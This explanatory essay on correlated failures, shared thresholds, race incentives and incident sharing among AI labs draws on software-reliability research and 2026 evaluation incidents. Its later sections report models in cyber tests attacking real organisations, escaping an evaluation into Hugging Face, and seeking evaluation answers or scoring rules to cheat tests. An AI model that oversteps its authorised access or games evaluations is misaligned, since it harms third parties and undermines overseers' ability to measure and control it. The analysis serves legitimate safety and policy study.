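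Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. Checking a figure like 3 in 10 million would take many millions of trials to produce enough failures to count. Labs will never have that many comparable cases, so they shouldn't put much trust in any safety argument that relies on such a number.

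### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software engineering in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers were already using related designs. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway signalling system turned the lights red if its two programs gave different results.

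In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

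Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about 10 times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure of 126 follows from the reported test statistic. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay in a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly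 similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

About half of the faults they found affected two or more programs. The researchers suggest this may be because testing is better at removing unusual mistakes than common ones. If so, this is the same pattern that worried Littlewood about the beta factor.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and too short a specification. They also said that their own experiments at UCLA had come out differently. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

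The reply is partisan but convincing on the main point. The UCLA researchers counted how often two programs contained identical faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also report that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed in much the same way as the UCLA ones, reached the same conclusion as theirs. They argue that the longer UCLA specification reduced diversity by telling programmers which algorithms to use. Similarly, an AI safety standard that prescribes a method in detail leaves less room for variety than one that specifies only what the method must achieve.

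The critics had a stronger objection to the experiment's limited scope. Students wrote the programs, which were a few hundred lines long and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson conceded in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), also found clear evidence that using several different versions of a program makes a system more reliable than using one. People still disagreed about how much more reliable, and the assumption that versions fail independently could no longer be defended.

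### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and had them write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and went on to the million tests that followed.

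Over half of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. That ratio is lower than the students', but it doesn't show that AI agents are more independent than people. Among programs written in the same language, the ratio ranged from about 17 to 155.

Using different agents did surprisingly little to make programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different agents. In 158 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was a geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

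Variety still helped: when the researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took majority votes, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting could remove a mistake only if no more than one of the three programs made it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on a wider range of tasks. They tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When a single model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of the gain possible with independent failures.

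These results apply only partly to labs' safety practices. Both studies are preprints about small, well-defined programs. Ron and colleagues ran each configuration once, on a single problem that is decades old, so the models may have learned about it in training. The improvement from voting also has no direct counterpart among labs, because if one lab's filter lets an attacker through, the other four can't overrule it.

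The reason for the joint failures probably does carry over to AI labs. In the terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, the agents and languages were different, but the methods were too similar. Five labs that build their own filters from similar models, for the same list of dangers, would be in much the same position.

### Weakest links and best shots

Which of these probabilities matters depends on the kind of harm. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between weakest-link and best-shot public goods. Public goods benefit everyone, whoever provides them. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets, as when a river floods a town over the lowest stretch of its embankment. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

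Keeping biological weapons out of reach is close to a weakest-link problem, since an attacker needs only one model that will help. Protecting model weights is similar, because a thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one copy. For these harms, the chance of at least one failure matters most, and raising the weakest lab to the standard of the best does the most good. A flaw shared by all five models is still worse than a flaw in one, because more attackers are likely to find a model that will help.

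With everyday fraud, each badly protected model adds to the number of victims, and that total is what matters. Whether several models fail at once makes little difference, so labs should use whichever practice works best.

Sharing a practice does the most damage when labs serve as one another's backup, because that is when harm grows most steeply. Even slight overlap is harmful in this case. If many companies use AI agents to write and check their software, and every lab's agents miss the same kind of security flaw, attackers could break into all of those companies at once. The defenders would have no model that could detect the flaw.

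Finding a danger is a best-shot problem, meaning that only one lab has to succeed, as long as it tells the others. Suppose each of five labs runs a test with a 30% chance of revealing some new deceptive behaviour. If they all run the same test, the chance that anyone finds the behaviour is still 30%. If they run five independent tests, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

A single danger can therefore call for both approaches. One good test is enough to discover that models have become able to help with a biological weapon, so it helps if labs test in different ways. But keeping that help from attackers requires good safeguards at every lab, so it also helps if the weaker labs copy the stronger ones.

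The 83% is too optimistic, though, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Suppose half of all dangerous behaviours are fairly obvious, and each lab's tests have a 60% chance of catching any one of them, while the other half are so well hidden that no lab's tests ever do. Each lab still has a 30% chance of catching a given behaviour overall. But the chance that at least one of the five labs catches it is now only 49%, and adding more labs that test in the same places could never raise it above 50%. A sixth lab would add more by looking for the hidden half, even if it rarely succeeded.

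## What common thresholds, tests and incident reports gain

Weaker labs can copy stronger ones only if someone can tell which labs are stronger, and the labs' own thresholds make that hard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) sets out the companies' definitions of a dangerous cyber model side by side. Magic, which builds coding models, asks among other things whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new software flaws. Meta describes outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Amazon asks whether a model helps a moderately skilled person beyond what public tools already allow.

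Common thresholds and tests would make the labs' results comparable. They might also hold labs with weak safety practices to a minimum standard and reduce the pressure to cut safety to compete. Common incident reports could let every lab learn from one lab's accident.

### Putting different thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues make the most detailed attempt at a common scale, which calculates expected harm per year. They propose it because labs set their thresholds with little justification and often check them with private tests, so outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed one.

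For cyberattacks, they start with an estimate of the harm that would happen without AI, $500 billion a year worldwide, and divide it among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts a model would make possible and how often those attempts would succeed. Part of the evidence comes from a test in which an AI agent tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

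Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Without AI, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and do $4 million of damage each, or $100 billion in total. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to such a model would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of those would succeed:

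5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion. The last step is to adjust this for how the lab releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the lab's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through the lab's servers with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
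| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The lab's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Their benchmark is the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, though the comparison is rough because California applies that figure to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. To get below $1 billion, a lab would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. A number like this is useful because an auditor could try to measure whether a lab keeps out more than 98% of the misuse, whereas a claim to limit a model to "trusted" customers is vague.

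The dollar figures deserve little trust, as Anterola and colleagues point out, because most of the inputs are their own guesses, including all the adjustments for how a lab releases the model. The $500 billion figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The estimates also leave out any benefit from defenders using the same models. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simpler attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

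A bigger problem is that those simpler attacks make up most of the total. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, fifty times the benchmark. The common scale therefore doesn't distinguish newly dangerous models from older ones.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the simulated attack, with a fixed budget of computation, is distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, so it would have crossed the threshold along with Mythos. A common threshold might have changed little in practice, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and added safeguards, and Anthropic restricted Mythos even without a cyber threshold. But it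 would have made Anthropic's restriction an obligation that outsiders could check.

The rule is supposed to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but it still allows this. It applies when the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, and with the Clopper–Pearson interval the proposal specifies, a single success in any number of trials is enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and a 92% chance in fifty. The labs would therefore have to agree on the number of trials as well as the test. The proposal requires them to fix that number in advance but doesn't say what it should be.

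Anterola and colleagues couldn't set a threshold for biological weapons. There are almost no past attacks from which to estimate the chance of success, and no validated test covers the whole path from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. The labs' lower thresholds use similar words, but even with identical wording, labs could still disagree about whether a model passed. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower biological threshold.

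Automated AI research turns out to be easier. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, averaged over a year, if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. OpenAI's is five times the rate for "several months". If that means three months, both amount to an extra year's worth of progress:

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Anterola and colleagues propose the second version as the common minimum because a model has to be more capable to trigger it. They apply it to Mythos. Over 134 days, Anthropic's best score on a combined index of benchmarks rose by 16 points, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

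But if progress continued at 2.66 times the old rate for a little over seven months, it would add the same extra year. That could be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, and the common threshold would never apply. A minimum that every lab can accept is likely to be the most lenient version, in which case it helps only at labs that had a weaker rule or none.

### Why a careful lab might cut corners

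A common minimum could help the stricter labs more if it reduced the competitive disadvantage of being strict. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this disadvantage with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

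A team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e, the "enmity", is how much the team minds losing. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The smaller µ is, the more a team can gain by cutting safety.

Suppose there are two labs, µ is 1, and each lab thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster (so e is also 1). Neither lab knows its own capability or the other's. Each can choose full safety or a slightly lower level, 0.8. Applying the rules of the model gives these average scores, with lab A's first:

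| | Lab B chooses full safety | Lab B chooses 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A chooses full safety | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| Lab A chooses 0.8 | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Each lab scores higher by choosing 0.8, whatever the other does. So both choose 0.8 and score 0.40, when they could each have scored 0.50, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 20%.

If the labs can go lower than 0.8, they will. Each gains by being a little less careful than the other until they reach

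s = µ / (e × n)

where n is the number of labs (if the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety). In this example s is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50% and each lab scores only 0.25. With five labs instead of two, the chance of a disaster is 80%. With two labs that mind losing half as much, it is zero.

If someone can enforce a minimum of 0.8 on both labs, the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 20% and both labs score higher, so they have good reason to want the rule. But neither has any reason to go above 0.8, so in this model both do only the minimum.

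A shared test that shows exactly who is ahead could make a race worse. In the model, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two labs know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows, and the lead is often small. A shared test of safeguards might do the opposite, because a lab that can see its rival being careful risks less by being careful itself. Armstrong and colleagues don't model that effect, but they suggest that teams could build trust and agree to move away from the dangerous outcome.

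The labs may not be in a race of this kind, because there is no obvious finishing line and being first isn't always an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, make much the same argument about competition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), but they acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

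Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which hurry to market too, don't abandon safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These are roughly the incentives Zuckerberg relies on when he argues against coordination. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, much of the harm may fall on people who never used it, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Those reasons still seem good for catastrophic misuse, but weaker for failures that a paying customer would notice, such as an agent deleting the customer's files. A lab has plenty of reason to prevent those without any agreement.

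Labs can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: the labs trust one another, they gain a lot if they all cooperate, they lose a lot if nobody does, a lab that cooperates alone doesn't lose much, and a lab that cheats doesn't gain much. Common tests mainly help with trust, and an enforced minimum limits the gain from cheating. At present, nobody could enforce the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. California can penalise a lab for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared one.

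### Clauses that let a lab follow its rivals down

Without enforcement, a lab that fears being the only careful one can protect itself by writing an exception into its rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows OpenAI to reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

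In a footnote to its earlier policy, Anthropic made a similar exception and promised to argue for regulation to the US government if it ever used that exception. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other developers do as much.

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its main commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's reason was the collective action problem it sees in pausing alone. A lab that falls behind also has less advanced models to study and probably less influence over what other labs do.

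The two-lab example supports only part of this reasoning. A lab that stays fully careful while its rival doesn't is worse off, with a score of 0.32 instead of 0.40. But its caution benefits everyone else, because the chance of a disaster is about 14% when one lab is fully careful, compared with 20% when neither is. That could change if the lab lost its influence over others by falling behind, but Anthropic would need to show that this effect was large enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

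The list from Askell and colleagues contains a better argument for these clauses. Companies are more willing to cooperate if they won't lose much when others don't, and an exception limits that loss. Without an exception, a lab might never make the commitment, or might drop it under pressure. With its clause, OpenAI at least tells the public in advance what would happen and attaches conditions.

The main criticism is that the lab itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" and whether relaxing its own would add meaningful risk, when it has a commercial reason to relax them. And if every lab adopted OpenAI's clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful lab. A common test of safeguards would give outsiders some way to check the lab's comparison.

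A lab can get the same result without a special clause by measuring risk against the models already on the market. This approach considers only marginal risk, the harm a new model adds. Amazon's cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This is sensible enough, because if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and denies other people a useful product.

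If each lab measures only the risk its model adds to what is already available, several releases can together raise the risk by more than the threshold without any one of them crossing it. Suppose a lab must add safeguards if its model raises an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and five labs in turn each release a model that adds 3 points. None of the models crosses the threshold, but together they raise the attacker's chance by 15 points. Measured from a fixed starting point, the second model would have brought the increase to 6 points and crossed the threshold.

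The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds prevent this. But the same slide could begin when Google DeepMind considers rivals' models in judging its safeguards.

The marginal-risk argument is most convincing when the rival's model is free to download, because nobody can take it back. If the rival runs the model on its own servers, it can still fix the safeguards, and a lab that relaxes its own in the meantime gives attackers another model to try. Labs could limit the exception to cases where the rival's model is downloadable, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Amazon's threshold does.

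### One plant's accident and another's warning

The case for common incident reports is simpler, because a lab loses less by hearing about an accident than by slowing down. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut off the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. Nobody had warned the operators there about Davis-Besse, and they made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

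Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at each AI lab about once in ten years. A lab that learns only from its own accidents waits ten years on average for the lesson. If five labs report to one another, and their accidents are independent, they wait about two. The lesson is also more useful to labs with similar systems, just as a reactor accident is more useful to study at plants with the same type of reactor. Shared practices make labs more similar, which can make them fail together but also makes one lab's failure a good warning to the rest, if it arrives before they fail too.

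Incident reports would also help set thresholds. California and the European Union now require these reports, and Anterola and colleagues expect them to replace some of the guesses in their calculation.

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. The institute collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to all its members. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account.

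A typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually none by 2010, according to figures that the institute's president, James Ellis, gave to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It's hard to say how much of this improvement the institute caused. The government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Since every company joined the institute, there is no group of non-members to compare them with.

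Peer review also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the unheeded warning had come from, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the institute's reviews nor the regulator's inspections had caught the damage during the years it was growing.

AI labs would find this arrangement harder to copy because they compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how a model failed can reveal how the lab built it. Most electricity companies had their own territories and lost little by helping one another. The nuclear companies also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Labs share some of that interest, but a lab could also hope to win customers from a rival that had an accident.

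The nuclear institute was also backed by a regulator that could close a plant, and no regulator has comparable authority over the labs. Reactors stay in service for decades, so a lesson from 1985 could still be useful in 1995, whereas labs replace their models within months. Everyone can also count emergency shutdowns in the same way, but labs have no agreed equivalent. Choosing one would be a good early task for them, because without it they couldn't tell whether sharing reports was working.

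### Raising the weakest labs and improving the best

The institute's history bears on a claim by Peter Cihon, a policy researcher, in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Cihon argues that companies adopt some standards, such as Wi-Fi, for their own benefit, but that standards that cost a company money and mostly benefit others need some form of enforcement. Cihon expects enforcement to be hardest to establish for safety in basic research, because customers never see how a lab runs its experiments.

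Cihon's main example of a costly standard that spread anyway is ISO 14001, which covers how companies manage their effect on the environment. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per site, yet by 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Cihon notes that the standard was particularly good at reaching middle-tier firms, which don't market themselves as green, but that it hasn't solved the larger environmental problems.

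O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung later argued that safety standards could serve as a "floor" against which people judge AI developers, even before any law requires them. Cihon agreed in a reply, but warned that it is hard for standards to influence the leading companies. Standards spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else, so the leaders already do most of what a standard requires.

This seems right for standards that set a minimum. It happens in the race model, where no lab goes above the minimum, and it would happen with the proposed threshold for automated AI research, which is more lenient than Anthropic's own. The nuclear institute is a partial counterexample. It grades plants against the best known practice, so the operators of a plant that has passed still learn that other plants did better. The typical reactor improved, which wouldn't have happened if the institute had improved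 only the worst plants. So a shared practice can probably improve the leaders if it keeps comparing them after they pass. AI labs have room to improve this way, since even the lab with the best-scoring safety framework could copy many clauses from its competitors.

The other half of the claim, that standards improve the least safe companies, may be overstated. ISO 14001 reached firms in the middle, and companies at the bottom can ignore a voluntary standard. Several AI developers haven't published a safety framework at all, and a voluntary threshold probably wouldn't change their minds. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how a standard can reach such companies through law. Safety experts agree on a practice, a standards body writes it down precisely, and a law then refers to the text. The written standard can be useful even before there is a law. A small lab may lack the staff to devise its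 own cyber test, but it could run one that came with a fixed number of trials, a fixed amount of computation and instructions for reading the result.

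## Relying on the same evaluators and tests

A shared cyber test is useful only if it measures what people think it measures and someone can run it safely. Few organisations can build a realistic test of a model's hacking ability, so several leading labs have hired the same one, a company in Tel Aviv called Irregular. It has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* In 2026, a mistake in Irregular's tests affected at least four labs, and their models broke into real organisations' computer systems.

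### Four labs and one open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without some of their usual safeguards because the aim was to measure their full capabilities. Irregular meant to seal the tests off from the internet, and Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

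The most detailed early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. In the last, an internal research model got into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

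Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Lab | Model | Real organisations affected | Public disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an internal research model | Three | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not named | One website | 4 August |
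| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | One | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini | Three | 18 September |

(The table leaves out Anthropic's fourth incident. Some of the affected organisations may be the same, because more than one lab's models attacked a site that shared its name with a fictional target.)

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue, which Irregular says came from "a single evaluation scenario". That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The incidents had the open connection in common. Irregular also says that such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot. Anthropic's rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

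Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. The labs may share responsibility. In Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, an unnamed source says that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

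Irregular's mistake played no part in a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Some reports, including The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), blame Irregular for that breach. However, OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the breach began in an internal evaluation, where the models had no direct internet access and found their own way out. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident at Irregular and stated that it was separate from the Hugging Face breach. The breach did lead to the discovery of Irregular's mistake.

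### What the labs gained and lost by sharing Irregular

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, and it told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. Google heard at about the same time.

Within eight days, one lab's disclosure had led to the discovery of a different problem at several labs, including the one that made the disclosure. Because these labs shared Irregular as a tester, the same repair could protect all of its clients. If each lab had used its own testing company, Anthropic's search might have protected only Anthropic.

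A shared company can also have more people checking it. Suppose each of four labs has a 30% chance of checking whether its testing company has really cut the internet connection. With four separate companies, each company's mistake has a 30% chance of being found. If the labs share one company and tell one another what they find, the chance is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Each lab might check a shared company less carefully because it expects the other labs to check. But the shared company would receive less scrutiny than a separate one only if each lab's chance of checking fell below 8.5%.

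Something similar may have happened at Irregular. Its mistake dates back to at least January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed it until late July. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents by testing the connection beforehand, watching the runs live or reading the records more thoroughly. Because the labs used the same company, they had more chances to find the mistake, but only if they ran checks like these.

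The labs also depended on Irregular and on one another for news of incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, although it had already told Google. In its public report, which The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates to 14 August, Irregular begins by explaining that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment. Google didn't comment publicly until five weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had found out. It told the Guardian that it had seen no need to disclose the matter publicly because its model had done no damage.

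Late disclosure made the incidents harder to interpret. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) points out that if four labs independently lose control of their models, people will worry about what the models can do. If one supplier misconfigures a test, the problem looks more like poor supplier management. Anyone who counted the four announcements as four independent warnings would have overestimated the evidence.

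But Irregular goes too far when it suggests that the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Anthropic took a similar view in July, when it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it has since changed its mind. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

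They also built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, every model had the same open connection, and some used it to take harmful actions much more often than others.

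### A different evaluator, a similar problem

Labs couldn't have avoided this kind of incident just by hiring a different evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. It was running a cyber exercise with some safety filters off and internet access deliberately on, so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

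AISI ran the exercise 122 times. Models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of those runs, Cyber Daily reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and Anthropic's models took the other 17. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026).

AISI's ten runs in 122, about 8%, is a far higher rate than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two rates measure different things. AISI gave every model internet access and included unsuccessful actions in its count. Anthropic looked for cases in which a model got into a real system, across a much more varied set of tests.

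EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes AISI's incident from a sandbox escape, in which a model gets out of a sealed test environment. AISI's models stayed inside their test environment but used their internet access in ways the institute hadn't authorised. Irregular left open a connection it should have closed.

The causes still overlap. Both evaluators gave capable models a hacking task with fewer safeguards than usual and incomplete instructions. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems the model could attack. AISI's instructions did, but they didn't explain what the model could do with the open internet. A lab that changes evaluators also still sends the same model, and Mythos 5 was responsible for both the most serious case at AISI and the case at Irregular that worries Anthropic most.

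AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Irregular did. AISI's exercise began on 25 July, and its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's earliest known incident went unnoticed for around six months. Other evaluators could adopt AISI's monitoring and still use their own tests.

Lahav and AISI have argued that controlled access to a realistic online environment may be the best way to test some models' hacking abilities. If they are right, evaluators will sometimes have to run these tests with a real internet connection and rely on clear instructions and monitoring to keep the models within bounds.

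### When everyone uses the same test

A shared test can mislead labs even if each runs it correctly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that many labs used to compare their models' programming ability. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers screened an earlier set for bad problems. OpenAI also used it in safety testing, to help judge how well models could act on their own.

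In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that had memorized the expected answer could pass a faulty test that a more capable model would fail, so a higher score near the top of the scale might reflect memorization.

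Everyone who compared models on SWE-bench Verified was exposed to the same error. But because the test was public and popular, one audit could correct it for everyone. If each lab had used a private test with similar faults, outsiders might never have found those faults.

METR's time-horizon measurements have a different limitation. METR gives models tasks of various lengths and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A simple version of the calculation is

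P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a skilled person would need, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

To estimate h well, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR can tell that h is large but not how large. This happened in May 2026, when METR estimated h at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

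Forecasters, labs and governments had all used METR's measurements to judge how fast AI was improving, so they all lost precision at the same time. This is a milder problem than SWE-bench Verified's, because METR could see the ceiling and warn people about it, while a hidden flaw can mislead everyone for as long as they trust the test.

#### How a common target attracts training

Labs can also weaken a shared test without cheating, just by trying to do well on it. Suppose a lab trains ten equally capable versions of a model, and their scores on a popular test vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the lab keeps the highest-scoring version, its score will on average be about 3 points above its true level. If every lab does this with the same test, the industry will seem to have improved by about 3 points even though no model has become more capable, and a different test would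 not show the gain.

Labs can then raise their scores further by training on problems that resemble the test. This sometimes makes the model better at the real task too. But the more closely the training problems match the test, the more likely the model is to learn habits that work only on the test.

Models sometimes try to cheat on tests. OpenAI reported that the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the solutions to their evaluation. METR, which investigated later, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the models were trying to improve their scores in a way that would have made the scores meaningless.

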